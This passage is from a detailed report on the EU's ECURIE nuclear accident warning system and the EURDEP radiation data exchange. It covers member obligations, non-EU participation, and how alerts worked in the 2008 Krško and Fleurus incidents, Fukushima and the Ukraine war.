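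Each organisation makes its data available at least once a day in normal times and at least every two hours in an emergency, though many do so hourly all year. Centres in Ispra, Freiburg and Luxembourg each collect all the data, so the exchange would continue if one failed. Since 2014, EURDEP has also passed European readings to the IAEA's worldwide monitoring system (European Commission, *EUropean Radiological Data Exchange Platform*, 2019).

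Europe still needs governments to send warnings, even with so many detectors. The European Commission states on the map itself that EURDEP "has no alerting function" and that nobody may act on the data without first consulting the organisation that supplied them. Most readings go online unchecked, because checking would delay them. Faulty instruments, calibration work, snow and heavy rain can all produce high values. Rain does so by washing natural radioactivity, which comes from radon gas, out of the air and onto the ground. High readings, even at several neighbouring stations, are therefore not proof of an accident by themselves.

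An automatic alarm triggered by rising radiation would have sent a false warning across Europe the day before the 2008 leak at Krško. Radiation rose briefly that day at monitoring stations around the plant, and German members of parliament asked whether it had already been leaking. Germany's radiation protection office examined the EURDEP readings and found that they had risen at all the stations at the same time, whereas a release from the plant would mainly have affected those downwind. The readings then fell in the way that is typical after rain, and about 10 millimetres of rain had fallen in Krško that day. Swiss findings also pointed to rain.

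EURDEP sends some notices automatically. De Cort lists compulsory ones to data providers when their readings stop arriving, and an optional one when a station records a high value. A high-value notice gives an expert reason to look more closely, but it cannot replace a notice under the Decision, because a dose-rate reading doesn't show what a government has decided to do or why.

Dose-rate detectors can also miss a real release. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, concentrations of radioactive material in European air were 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than after Chernobyl, and the detectors registered no rise. Only samplers that draw large volumes of air through a filter could detect the material. Sangiorgi and colleagues explain that in most of these samplers, staff change the filter by hand once or twice a week and then measure it in a laboratory, so the result may take more than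 a week to reach EURDEP. The concentrations were too low to endanger Europeans, so the delay mattered little for health, but it matters more to a government that has to reassure a worried public or trace an unexplained release.

### Tests, and where the chain can fail

Article 5 requires the Commission and the competent authorities to agree on detailed procedures for sending messages and to test them at regular intervals. De Cort and colleagues described three kinds of test in 2011. CoDecS automatically checked every national station each day. Several times a year, the Commission contacted national offices without warning to see whether anyone would respond. Once a year, it ran a full accident simulation to train the competent authorities.

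A daily check can reveal a broken computer, and an unannounced call can reveal an unstaffed desk or a wrong phone number, but only the simulation shows whether officials can fill in the form sensibly and understand what others have sent. With WebECURIE there are no national CoDecS stations left to check, so up-to-date phone numbers and working logins probably matter more now.

Little is public about how states have performed in recent ECURIE exercises. The European Court of Auditors' *Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty* (2020) says that the system generally functioned well and that some improvements were possible. That finding is vague, and more is known about the IAEA's exercises. The largest kind takes place every three to five years, and Yeni Şafak's *UN nuclear watchdog wraps up major global nuclear emergency exercise in Romania* (2025) describes the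 latest, a 36-hour simulation of a severe accident at the Cernavodă plant with over 75 countries. Romania is an EU member, so a real accident there that led to an evacuation would also require an ECURIE alert. But a good result in an IAEA exercise is only indirect evidence about ECURIE, because ECURIE has its own website, forms and relay.

Exercises can even introduce a fault. The form that Slovenia used in 2008 had a field prefilled with the word "Exercise", because the form had only been used for exercises. The German government thought that Slovenian officials had probably overlooked the field, so a real event reached Austria marked as a drill. A form prefilled for real events would risk the opposite mistake, a drill that looks like an accident. Making the sender choose each time would avoid both defaults, though it would take a few extra seconds.

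Confidentiality is a less obvious weak point. The Commission's duty to forward messages is subject to Article 6, which lets recipients use information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. It is unclear from the article whether the Commission may withhold confidential information from other member states or must forward it with a restriction on its use. Under the 2003 agreement, the Commission may not pass such information to non-members. A government could therefore tell every country about an evacuation but keep the cause of the accident from some of the countries downwind.

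## Who is bound by ECURIE, how firmly, and how outsiders join

ECURIE messages go to governments with different obligations. The EU's 27 member states can be taken to court if they fail to warn the others. A few countries outside the EU have accepted similar duties under an agreement that doesn't provide for a court. A larger number share radiation readings without promising to warn anyone.

### Enforcement inside the EU

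Decision 87/600 binds every member state because the Council of the European Communities addressed it to them all, and the European Commission enforces it. If the Commission believes a government has broken the rules, it writes to ask for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a formal opinion with a deadline, and can then take the state to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A state that ignores a judgment can face a second case and a fine. Member states can also sue one another, though they seldom do, and none can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction.

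The Convention has no enforcer comparable to the Commission. The IAEA passes on notifications but cannot bring a case against a state that fails to send one. Another party has to take up the dispute through a slow procedure, and states may opt out of its final, binding stage. A government considering a complaint also has to weigh its wider relations with the other state, which is less of a concern for the Commission.

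In this respect ECURIE is clearly the stricter system. It is less clear how much this helps in an emergency, because a court case takes years and the Decision's loose wording on timing and content would make some breaches hard to prove. The threat of a case probably helps most before an emergency. For example, a government that leaves its contact point unstaffed at night is plainly breaking Article 5, and the Commission can discover this with a phone call.

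The Council has since added a broader duty to cooperate. Under Article 99 of Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which sets the EU's basic standards for radiation protection, a member state with an emergency on its territory must promptly contact the countries likely to be affected, inside or outside the EU, to share its assessment and coordinate protective measures. This duty applies whether or not the government has decided to protect its own public, so it covers the outbound release that Decision 87/600 leaves out.

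The directive is less precise about warnings than the Decision, however. Article 99 has no equivalent of the Decision's nine-item list of contents, and it lets states choose a suitable channel. Like the 1980 directive, the directive takes effect through national legislation, so the duty officer's instructions may differ between countries.

Article 35 of the Euratom Treaty also lets the Commission enter member states' radioactivity monitoring facilities and check how well they work. This matters for ECURIE because governments use one another's readings to check what the state with the accident reports. Inspectors can find a broken or badly placed detector, but only exercises and real emergencies can test whether a government would send a prompt warning.

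### What a member state can hold back

The national security exception in Article 3 of the Decision covers only the detailed information about the accident. The initial notice, which reports the protective measures and the reasons for them, comes under Article 2, which has no such exception. A government could therefore refuse to describe the inside of a sensitive plant but would still be legally required to report an evacuation around it.

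Article 6, which protects confidential information, also bars the Commission from circulating information about any site of the Joint Research Centre, its own research service, unless the host state agrees. Read literally, this means that after an accident at the centre's Ispra site, Italy would still have to warn any member state likely to be affected, but the Commission could inform the others only with Italy's consent.

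Military installations are outside the system. The Court of Justice held in 2005, in a case about a British naval training reactor (C-61/03), that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy, and it ruled the same way in 2006 in a case about repairs to a nuclear submarine in Gibraltar (C-65/04). Since the Decision rests on the Treaty, it cannot oblige France to report an accident on a French nuclear submarine. A neighbour that took widespread measures against the fallout would probably still have to report them.

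### The 2003 agreement for countries outside the EU

Euratom drew up its agreement for non-member states in January 2003, intending it for 14 countries. Twelve have since joined the EU, and the Decision replaced the agreement for each one on the day it joined. The other two are Turkey and Switzerland, and Switzerland already had an arrangement with Euratom from 1995. Other countries can join the agreement only if Euratom invites them, whereas any state can join the Convention.

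A joining country has to notify the Commission when it decides on widespread measures to protect its public, much as a member state does. According to the text that the National Assembly of Serbia reproduces, it must also:

- name a competent authority, and a contact point that is available day and night
- put ECURIE's existing procedures into practice within three months of signing
- report its own measures and radiation readings after receiving someone else's warning
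- pay its own costs.

In return, the Commission must promptly tell the joining country when a member state has decided on widespread measures, and must pass on other countries' readings and recommendations. A small country with few detectors and no reactors benefits from this arrangement, because it will probably never have an accident to report and it gets information from across the continent.

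An outside country that joins still gets less than a member state. Under the Decision, a state in an emergency must directly warn the member states likely to be affected, but neither text extends this duty to participating countries. If France evacuated a town near Geneva, ECURIE's rules would require it to notify the Commission but not Switzerland, which would have to wait for the Commission to pass the news on. That step took half an hour in the Krško case of 2008. Switzerland does not depend on this route, since it also has the Convention and its own agreement with France.

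A country that joins by agreement also has somewhat weaker obligations than a state bound by the Decision. The agreement omits the Decision's request that states announce measures they are about to take. Its security exception is also broader, because it covers any information that would jeopardise national security and doesn't require the country to send even a basic notice in such cases. In principle, a participating country could cite national security and send nothing.

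Participating countries have only observer status in the group that manages ECURIE. However, another article requires their consent, along with that of the Commission and the EU governments, for any later changes to the detailed procedures. This seems to give them more than an observer's role, and the text does not explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

The Decision and the 2003 agreement differ most in enforcement. The agreement has no procedure for settling disputes, and the Commission could not take Norway to the Court of Justice for failing to send a notification. Any party can leave the agreement with three months' notice, and if Euratom itself withdraws, the agreement ends for everyone. A member state that disliked the Decision would have to leave Euratom or persuade the Council to change the Decision.

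On paper, a country can join quickly. The agreement takes full effect for it three months after accession, but it can take part provisionally as soon as the Commission has its signed copy and contact details. This rule is sensible for a warning system because ratification can take years and an accident could happen in the meantime.

### Today's members and candidates

In 2018, De Cort listed Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia as full members of ECURIE alongside the 28 states that then made up the EU. Iceland, Montenegro, Serbia and Turkey were candidates. Turkey had been eligible for 15 years by then, so an invitation does not always lead to membership.

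Serbia has since gone further. Its government approved the plan to join in December 2022, a parliamentary committee agreed to provisional application two weeks later, and the head of its nuclear regulator signed the agreement in May 2023. Full ratification took longer. The Commission's 2024 report on Serbia's progress towards EU membership found that the country had made no progress on adopting the agreement, but the National Assembly has now ratified it by law.

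The Serbian government's stated reasons for joining give some idea of how the agreement looks to a country outside the EU. It expected better information for estimating the public's exposure in an emergency, and no direct cost to the state. It also assured parliament that Serbia would not have to hand over information that could endanger national security.

The same document lists only the 27 EU states and Switzerland as signatories, omitting Norway and North Macedonia. This is probably because the list is old, not because those two have left. The EU also had 27 members between 2007 and 2013, and the passage describes ECURIE as running on CoDecS, the program that WebECURIE has replaced. De Cort's list is better evidence, although it is eight years old.

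EU candidates have a reason outside the agreement to comply with it, because the Commission reviews their progress towards membership every year and counts a missing ratification against them. The Commission cannot put this pressure on Norway or Switzerland, which are not applying for membership.

#### Ukraine

Ukraine was not a candidate for ECURIE in 2018, but it is now close to joining. The Commission invited it, and the Ukrainian president submitted a bill on 11 June 2026. Joining is part of Ukraine's negotiating position on energy in its EU membership talks, according to the Verkhovna Rada Committee on Freedom of Speech's *Про розгляд законопроєкту за реєстр. №0377 від 11.06.2026р* (2026), the parliamentary committee's opinion backing the bill. Parliament passed the bill on 12 November with 244 votes in favour. Oleh Korikov, the head of the nuclear regulator, says in BIN.ua's *Рада ухвалила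 закон про приєднання України до системи раннього сповіщення EСURIE* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the vote, that the country will gain access to verified radiation data from its EU neighbours.

Even after the vote, Ukraine cannot begin provisional participation until the Commission receives the signed agreement and the contact details.

Under the new law, the agreement does not apply in temporarily occupied territory. This excludes the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. Ukraine could hardly promise to report on the condition of reactors it does not control. But the trigger also covers abnormal radioactivity that a country detects "within or outside its territory". If a release from an occupied plant reached land under Kyiv's control and the government ordered widespread measures there, Ukraine would have to notify the Commission,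 which would not be required under a rule that depended only on who operates the reactor.

The technical connection will probably take longer than the legal one. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine to receive over EUR22 mln from European partners* (2025) describes an agreement for €22.6 million of European funding for several nuclear safety projects within five years. One is a nationwide automated monitoring system linked to ECURIE, EURDEP and the IAEA's equivalent of EURDEP. Ukraine doesn't need to finish this network to send and receive ECURIE messages. A staffed office and access to the website should be enough.

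#### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom was a full member of ECURIE until it left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, after which a transition period ran to the end of the year. The negotiators at first intended to keep fairly close ties. A draft of their declaration on the future relationship, in Lewik's *Brexit political declaration*, envisaged a nuclear agreement that would let the UK take part in the EU's monitoring systems as a third country.

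The agreement that followed is weaker on this point. The UK government and Euratom's *Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2020) commits the two sides to continue cooperating in the "subject matters" that ECURIE and EURDEP cover. Euratom then "may invite" the UK to take part in the systems themselves. This gives the UK no right to an invitation and does not oblige it to send an ECURIE alert after an accident at a British reactor. Any duties and benefits would depend on the terms the Commission offered and the UK accepted.

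British and EU governments still have to warn one another under the Convention, which the agreement lists among the treaties that bind both sides. The UK also has its own agreements with neighbours such as Denmark and the Netherlands. But in 2020 it lost the automatic right to receive every member's notices, including those about food bans and other measures taken far from any border.

The British agreement has a better process for settling disputes than the 2003 agreement. Either side can send an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose ruling is binding. But the arbitrators can only hold the parties to what they promised, and a promise to cooperate in a subject is so general that it is hard to break. The agreement also forbids either side from reducing protection below the level they shared at the end of 2020, including in emergency preparedness. A lawyer might argue that refusing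 to exchange urgent warnings would breach this clause, though it seems to have been written for safety standards.

### EURDEP's wider circle

Far more participants from outside the EU share measurements through the EURDEP platform than have joined ECURIE. In 1996 EURDEP had 12 participants, and Norway was the only one outside the EU. By 2018, De Cort counted 44, including 16 from outside the EU, only three of which were full members of ECURIE. Russia had joined EURDEP in 2003, Belarus in 2015 and Ukraine in 2016, and Canada and Hong Kong were among the most recent to join.

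Outsiders join EURDEP under a memorandum that is not legally binding, and they exchange readings on the same terms as EU members. The public sees a more limited version, without downloads or weather data, and each country sets the delay before its own readings appear there.

| Group | Duty to warn | What a country receives | If it fails to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | The Commission, and directly any member states likely to be affected | Notices and readings from all members, with limits on confidential information | The Commission can take it to the Court of Justice |
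| Countries in the 2003 agreement | The Commission only | Notices and readings through the Commission, except confidential information | The agreement provides no procedure |
| EURDEP participants outside ECURIE | None under EURDEP | Readings from the other participants | No breach of EURDEP's terms |

A country in the last group may still have to warn others under the Convention or a bilateral agreement, as Russia and Belarus do.

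The looser terms allowed the inclusion of governments that were unlikely to accept ECURIE's duties or be invited to join it. This was useful to their neighbours. Belarus joined EURDEP about five years before it started up its first nuclear power plant, at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Readings from the Belarusian side of the border could give Lithuania an early sign of a problem.

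But a government that has made no binding promise can switch off its data just when others most want to see it. EURDEP automatically sends a notice when a network's dose-rate readings stop arriving, but only after 48 hours. A gap may also have an ordinary technical cause or result from war. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Russian forces damaged the automated monitoring system around Chernobyl while occupying the plant. De Cort's list dates from before that invasion, so it doesn't show whether Russia and Belarus still exchange readings with the rest.

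EU member states did not all join early either. Decision 87/600 had obliged them to report readings in an emergency since the late 1980s, yet Italy joined EURDEP only in 2002, and Belgium in 2003, the same year as Russia. Italy and Belgium could have reported by other means, so their late entry does not show that they broke the law. It does suggest that states can be legally bound to share data many years before they join a system for exchanging it.

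EURDEP may also prepare countries for ECURIE. All four of the 2018 candidates were already sending it readings, as was Ukraine. The EU has paid for some of this groundwork, for instance through the EXTRA-EURDEP project, which worked on data exchange and emergency preparedness with Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia (EU Reporter's *Enhancing radiological data exchange and strengthening co-operation in nuclear safety*). But Iceland had shared readings since 2004 and Turkey since 2006, and neither had become a full member of ECURIE by 2018. After the largely technical work of connecting its detectors, a country still has to make a political decision to promise to report its own emergencies.

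## How ECURIE has worked in real incidents

The best-documented uses of ECURIE were in two small events in 2008. In June, Slovenia sent an alert about a leak that endangered nobody. In August, Belgium sent one about a release of radioactive iodine, more than three days after its nuclear regulator learned of it.

### Krško, 4 June 2008

Slovenia and Croatia jointly own Krško, Slovenia's only nuclear power plant. The times below come from the *Annual Report 2008 on the Radiation and Nuclear Safety* (2009) by the regulator, the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration; *Information on unusual event* (2008) by the operator, NEK; and an IAEA statement in Trend's *IAEA says Slovenian nuke plant alert low-level* (2008).

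- **15:07** Operators notice that the primary circuit, which carries water through the reactor core, is losing coolant.
- **15:56** The plant declares an "unusual event", the lowest of Slovenia's four emergency levels.
- **16:09** The regulator's duty inspector tells its director, who calls in part of the emergency team.
- **16:50** Operators begin to reduce the reactor's power.
- **17:38** The regulator sends its first ECURIE message to the Commission.
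- **18:20** The IAEA learns of the leak, by its own account.
- **18:35 to 19:00** The regulator sends reports to the IAEA, Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy.
- **About 19:30** The Commission issues a press release.
- **19:50** The nuclear chain reaction stops.
- **12:40 the next day** The plant cancels the unusual event.

At Slovenia's Krsko plant, about three cubic metres of water an hour leaked through a failed valve seal, and all of it stayed inside the containment building. The plant's ordinary pumps could replace the loss, so its emergency systems did not have to start. *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia's Krsko* (Dalton and Shepherd, 2008) reports a provisional rating of 0 on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7.

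Slovenia took no protective measures and expected no release, so Decision 87/600 did not require it to notify anyone, and neither did the Convention. ECURIE's members discussed the case with the Commission in November 2008. According to the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, they agreed that Slovenia had not needed to send an alert and that an information message would have been enough. The German government told the Bundestag that Slovenia itself admitted overreacting.

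Similar but larger leaks had occurred at French plants. Enerzine (2008), a French energy news site, mentions one of 20 cubic metres an hour at Tricastin in July 1991, when ECURIE already existed. If Krško was the first alert, as several reports claimed, then the Tricastin leak did not prompt one, even though it was nearly seven times as large as the leak at Krško.

Slovenia sent its message two and a half hours after the operators noticed the leak. It was not obliged to send one, but in a fast-moving accident that would be a long wait. The Commission was quicker, relaying the message to other countries in 22 minutes by Slovenia's record (18:00) or 30 minutes by Germany's (18:08). A presentation by Augustin Janssens, then head of the Commission's radiation protection unit (Janssens, in *The 2011 Tohoku Pacific Earthquake and the Accident at Fukushima NPP*), gives the standard as one hour.

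### The form marked "exercise"

The next day Slovenia's environment minister, Janez Podobnik, apologised because his officials had used "the wrong form". Journalists linked this phrase to two different mistakes, both of which probably happened. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* took it to mean that the regulator had alerted the Commission to a leak that did not justify an alert. But DW quoted Podobnik as talking about a form marked "exercise".

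Accounts also differ on who received the "exercise" form. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, says Austria, Italy and Hungary did. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Commission's own warning reached some governments as a drill.

The evidence favours Digges's account. Germany received ECURIE messages that evening but no alert through the IAEA's system, and its government told parliament that nothing marked as an exercise had arrived. Switzerland's alarm centre, the Nationale Alarmzentrale, also learned of the leak through ECURIE, and its *Störfall im KKW Krsko, Slowenien* (2008) described a real incident. Austria, Italy and Hungary, unlike Germany, received a separate report directly from Slovenia, and that report almost certainly carried the word "exercise". The German government attributed the error to a prefilled field in the ECURIE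 form, but this is hard to reconcile with Germany receiving a copy that was not marked as an exercise.

According to the Slovenian times, the alert to the Commission went out before the misleading message, whereas Digges also gives the opposite order. The earliest the first direct report could have left was 18:35, at least 27 minutes after the Commission forwarded the alert. Austrian officials therefore probably already had the genuine alert when they received a second message describing the same event as a drill. Austria's environment minister complained about this contradiction, and Austria tested for radioactivity at the border but found nothing unusual.

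Accounts differ on how long the confusion lasted. Podobnik said officials had spotted the error "in a few minutes" and corrected it, according to AtomWatch (2008), a blog that reposts nuclear news. Digges writes that neighbours were uninformed for some hours. Both could be true if the regulator noticed quickly but the correction was slow to reach the people who needed it.

#### Croatia and the IAEA

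Pavle Kalinic, whom Digges describes as head of the Croatian emergencies bureau, said that "friends from Austria" had told him about the incident, although Croatia should have heard through three other channels. The German government listed Croatia among the countries connected to ECURIE, the Slovenian regulator recorded sending it a direct report, and the IAEA said that it had informed Croatia too. Kalinic called the late news insulting, given that Croatia co-owned the plant.

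These accounts may be compatible. International warnings go to the offices a government has named, and Kalinic's bureau may not have been one of them. Croatian officials may also have received the form marked "exercise" and seen no reason to pass it on. Some Croatian media accused the national electricity company of keeping the leak secret for more than three hours. The warning could have stalled inside Croatia, as it did inside Germany, where the regional authorities got official notice more than two hours after the Commission forwarded the alert.

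The IAEA relayed the news to Austria, Croatia, Hungary and Italy at Slovenia's request. It said it first heard from Slovenia at 18:20, but according to the regulator's records, the report went out at 18:35 or later. Perhaps someone telephoned before sending the form.

Slovenia's direct reports to its neighbours failed because they were late and at least some were mislabelled. ECURIE compensated for this in Austria, Hungary and Italy by delivering a correctly labelled message first, and the IAEA provided another copy. However, ECURIE sent accurate facts about a minor leak with the urgency of an emergency.

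### How the leak became European news

The governments that received the alert could see from Slovenia's messages that nothing had escaped. The public alarm began when the Commission issued a press release at about 19:30, saying that it was publishing the news "for the sake of transparency" (European Commission, 2008). Agence France-Presse had published a story by 19:48, and many journalists across Europe then pressed national regulators for information until the next day.

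At first the Commission defended the alert. A spokesman promised that it would inform the public of every such incident, according to Trend's *EU defends Slovenia nuclear alert, promises more in future* (2008). Even Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, found the alert puzzling because the system was meant for major accidents. Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said he would rather have one unnecessary alert than too few.

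By November, Commission officials had come to agree that the press release was too alarming and that they would consult the country concerned before publishing another, though they kept the right to publish. The Commission also prepared better criteria for when to report. Events like the one at Krško would in future go out as information messages with a new keyword, "incident". This is the Slovenian regulator's account of the meeting, and the regulator had an interest in sharing the blame, but the changes it lists are specific enough to be believable.

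Slovenia's decision to notify everyone of a trivial leak led to a public apology and an inquiry by its own government. The inquiry found the response broadly in order, with some deficiencies, and recommended better procedures and regular exercises. Duty officers elsewhere who remember the episode might well hesitate to report the next minor event. A separate keyword for such events reduces that risk if both press officers and regulators understand it.

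### Fleurus, August 2008

The National Institute for Radioelements at Fleurus, about 40 kilometres south of Brussels, extracts radioactive isotopes from irradiated uranium for hospitals. On 22 August 2008 it drained fresh liquid waste from two small tanks into a large one that was almost empty. The liquids reacted with each other and gave off iodine-131, which escaped through the chimney.

The release came to about 47 gigabecquerels (47 billion radioactive decays per second), a little more than the site's permit allowed for a whole year. The 47-gigabecquerel figure comes from three Belgian officials, Vandecasteele, Sonck and Degueldre (2011), in *Rejet accidentel d'iode-131 par l'IRE sur le site de Fleurus*. *Lessons learnt from an accidental release of 45 GBq 131I in Fleurus* (2011), a conference paper, gives 45 gigabecquerels and puts the peak on the weekend of 23 and 24 August.

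- **Friday 22 August.** The release begins. The monitor on the exhaust air is faulty, so no alarm sounds.
- **Sunday 24 August.** With the monitor repaired, an alarm sounds at about 13:30. The employee on call takes it for another technical fault.
- **Monday 25 August.** The alarm sounds again at 05:00, and the safety engineer starts looking for the source. The operator tells Bel V, the regulator's technical subsidiary, at about 14:00 and the regulator itself at about 17:30.
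- **Tuesday 26 August.** Inspectors visit and the regulator stops production. Belgium provisionally rates the event at level 3. New charcoal filters sharply reduce the release.
- **Wednesday 27 August.** The French regulator learns of the release, according to World Nuclear News' *Medical plant shut down after emission*. The first dose estimates are low, and Belgium's energy minister makes a reassuring statement.
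- **Thursday 28 August.** Grass samples show more iodine than Belgium's reference level for milk production. The government activates its emergency plan in the afternoon. In the evening it advises people up to five kilometres north-east of the site to avoid local fruit, vegetables and milk. The ECURIE alert reaches the Commission at 23:31.

#### Why the alert could wait 78 hours

The alert at 23:31 on Thursday came 78 hours after 17:30 on Monday, about 106 hours after the alarm that the employee misread on Sunday, and more than six days after the release began. The operator was responsible for the first three days, and the Belgian authorities for the rest.

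Belgium nevertheless seems to have complied with Decision 87/600, because the duty to notify the Commission began only when the government decided on measures to protect the general public. That happened on Thursday evening, and the alert followed within hours. By then the authorities had known about the release for three days, closed the factory and given the event a serious rating, but none of these was a measure to protect the general public.

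The Decision makes a softer request that governments announce measures they intend to take. Following it might have brought the notice forward to Thursday afternoon, which would have removed only a few of the 78 hours. The Commission's press release, reprinted in Agriculture XPRT's *Belgian nuclear authorities alert EC about measures taken*, described notice of intended measures as a requirement, but the legal text says only "should".

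Belgium may not have been obliged to send an alert at all. The advice covered roughly 20 square kilometres, a quarter-circle with a radius of five kilometres. The European Commission called it a restriction on food, but Vandecasteele and colleagues describe recommendations that residents could ignore. A government that wanted to avoid attention could have argued that the advice was not "wide-spread" and sent nothing.

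A trigger based on the event's severity would have handled both 2008 cases better. According to the German government, states already have to report an event to the IAEA's INES system within 24 hours if they expect to rate it at level 2 or higher. With the same rule in ECURIE, Belgium would have had to notify by 27 August, and Slovenia would not have had to report its level 0 leak. The weakness of such a rule is that the country with the accident chooses the rating. World Nuclear News noted at the time that Belgium might revise its level 3 rating, since that level normally requires a greater potential exposure.

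#### The doses and the regulator's lessons

The delay did little harm. Using cautious assumptions, Vandecasteele and colleagues put the highest effective dose (a measure of risk to the whole body) at 10 microsieverts for an adult and 28 for a child under two. The child's thyroid could have received 571 microsieverts. Belgium considers iodine tablets for children at 10 millisieverts to the thyroid, more than 17 times that dose. Even if the authorities had been notified immediately, they would have had no reason to hand out tablets or keep people indoors.

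Officials also offered free thyroid checks to reassure residents. They had prepared for about 3,000 people, and 1,320 came. No one had a reading above the detectors' limit. The iodine in locally produced milk stayed below 30 becquerels per litre. On 30 August the government withdrew the advice about milk and reduced the affected area to three kilometres, and on 7 September it withdrew the remaining advice.

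But nobody could be sure on Monday that the release would stay small. According to an emergency estimate, the tank held up to 37 terabecquerels of iodine-131, nearly 800 times what escaped. The estimate was deliberately pessimistic, because it ignored iodine trapped in filters and pipes, but it was one of the regulator's reasons for asking the government to activate the emergency plan. For three days, Belgium's neighbours (apart from France, which heard on Wednesday) had no ECURIE notice of a source that Belgian experts thought might release far more. An early information message would have taken Belgium little effort and given its neighbours time to check their stocks of iodine tablets.

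Vandecasteele and colleagues draw lessons mostly about communication inside Belgium. Operators must report quickly and follow the agreed alert procedure. Authorities must share what they know, so that a minister does not reassure the public the day before officials activate an emergency plan. They praise the mayor of Fleurus for passing information to residents. They also found that daily meetings of a few hours made good use of scarce staff, but add that the situation was closer to cleaning up after an accident than to managing an acute crisis. None of their lessons concerns the delay in alerting other countries, which is a surprising omission for a regulator that had the facts on Monday.

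### How often states send messages

The Commission does not seem to publish a running total of ECURIE messages, so any count depends on scattered remarks. News agencies reported that the Krško leak had activated the system for the first time since 1987, and Digges attributes this claim to Ferran Tarradellas, the Commission's energy spokesman. According to Enerzine, Tarradellas said only that it was the first time such information had been made *public* at European level. Enerzine's version fits better with his remark, reported by DW, that states used the system frequently.

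The message about Krško was probably the first sent as a formal alert, and any earlier messages were probably voluntary information, but no official list confirms this.

According to a Commission spokesman cited by Trend, there were two nuclear incidents in Europe in 2005, two in 2006, none in 2007 and three in 2008 up to early June. These are probably the events that governments had told the Commission about. They cannot be all the incidents in Europe, because the IAEA's records contained 19 rated events from Krško alone. One of the incidents the spokesman counted was the arrest of two men at Sweden's Oskarshamn plant after a check found traces of explosive on a bag, which would make sense as an information message but not as an alert. If the figures do count government reports, states were sending about two a year.

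Some smaller events had also been reported slowly before 2008. In May 1998 a Spanish steelworks melted a caesium source hidden in scrap metal, and radioactive caesium drifted across Europe. Members of the Austrian Parliament alleged that Spain's regulator had learned of it on 9 June and told its EU partners three days later. In its reply, the Austrian government reported air readings of up to 200 millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre, a tiny amount. Its laboratory had these results only on 12 June because the filters collected air for a week at a time. Decision 87/600 set no deadline for Spain to notify others because Spain had not taken widespread protective measures.

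Krško and Fleurus are the only two alerts with a clear public record. That is roughly the number one would expect if governments were obeying the rule, since new accidents have rarely led EU countries to evacuate towns or restrict food over large areas. Such measures would be very hard to hide, so it is unlikely that many mandatory alerts are missing. The list does not show whether governments kept smaller releases to themselves, because the Decision did not require alerts for those.

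Two alerts are also weak evidence of how ECURIE would cope with a severe accident. Each event involved a single site and did not disrupt telephones, roads or offices, and both came before WebECURIE replaced the old software. Because real alerts are rare, duty officers get little practice in sending them.

### Fukushima, 2011

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was far larger than either of these, but it was too distant to require alerts in Europe. HERCA, the association of European radiation protection authorities, confirmed that contaminated air had arrived and that no protective actions were necessary. Governments still had to answer questions about travel, ships and imported goods, and they gave their citizens very different advice.

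The Commission used ECURIE to reduce these differences. On 15 April, five weeks after the accident, it sent member states an information message about ships and containers from Japan. It proposed that ports take further action when radiation one metre from a surface was more than 0.2 microsieverts an hour above the natural background, and it asked states to report their checks. The guidance was not binding. Ports found very few contaminated containers in the first month and none after that, and the Commission withdrew the guidance in July. This was a useful way to coordinate trade rules, though quite different from a state warning its neighbours about an accident.

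Janssens (2013), in *EU Basic Safety Standards and European response to the Fukushima accident*, admits a weakness that the 2008 cases had already exposed. Because information messages are voluntary, officials remained unsure when to send one, even though the agreed manual contained guidance. Janssens ran the unit that operated the system, so this admission is better evidence than an outsider's complaint.

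EURDEP was more directly useful. Its dose-rate detectors, at more than 4,000 points in 32 countries, registered no rise, which was reassuring. The Commission asked countries for more results from air filters to measure the faint traces that had arrived. According to De Cort and colleagues, about 12 countries sent theirs in EURDEP's standard format. Another 17 used other formats, which staff had to convert, partly by hand. The resulting collection included most of Europe's air measurements from the first two months. In a nearer accident, with decisions to make within hours, converting files from 17 countries would have been a serious bottleneck.

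### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine was outside ECURIE when Russia invaded in February 2022 and Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, so an accident there would not have obliged Ukraine to send an ECURIE alert. EU governments would have depended on notice under the Convention, readings Ukraine shared through EURDEP, and their own detectors. Any member state that then took widespread measures would have had to alert the others.

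Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to preparations that are better documented than any messages. Within days, the EU's group of national nuclear regulators held an extraordinary meeting on the risks. In *Speech by Simson at ENSREG plenary meeting*, the energy commissioner at the time said that the Commission was inviting Ukraine to join ECURIE. By March 2024, the Commission had also modelled the effects of a nuclear accident in Ukraine (Eunews, 2024). The Joint Research Centre's *Impact of the Russian aggression against Ukraine on EC-JRC activities* (2022) lists ECURIE as the secure channel for an emergency and EURDEP as the monitoring tool, but leaves member states responsible for alerting and protecting their citizens.

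On 14 February 2025 a drone hit the steel arch that covers Chernobyl's destroyed reactor and tore a hole in it. The IAEA had staff at the site and reported that radiation levels remained normal. Ukraine was still outside ECURIE, and no EU country had to protect its public, so nobody was required to send an ECURIE alert. There is no public record of a voluntary message about the strike, but someone may have sent one. The European Commission lets authorities use WebECURIE for events below the mandatory trigger, and only authorised officials can read the messages.

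## What neighbouring states promise each other in bilateral agreements

Decision 87/600 let Belgium wait to send an alert about Fleurus until it had decided to take measures to protect its own public. Some pairs of neighbouring states have promised each other earlier warnings. In 1986, Denmark and Sweden agreed to warn each other if trouble at a nuclear plant was serious enough to raise its alert level, even if no radioactive material had escaped. They also agreed to exchange information about their plants in normal times, which neither the Convention nor ECURIE requires.

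Most of the texts discussed here are in the IAEA's 1990 collection. It contains only what governments sent in, so it may be missing some agreements. States may also have replaced some of the texts since then.

### The first Nordic agreements

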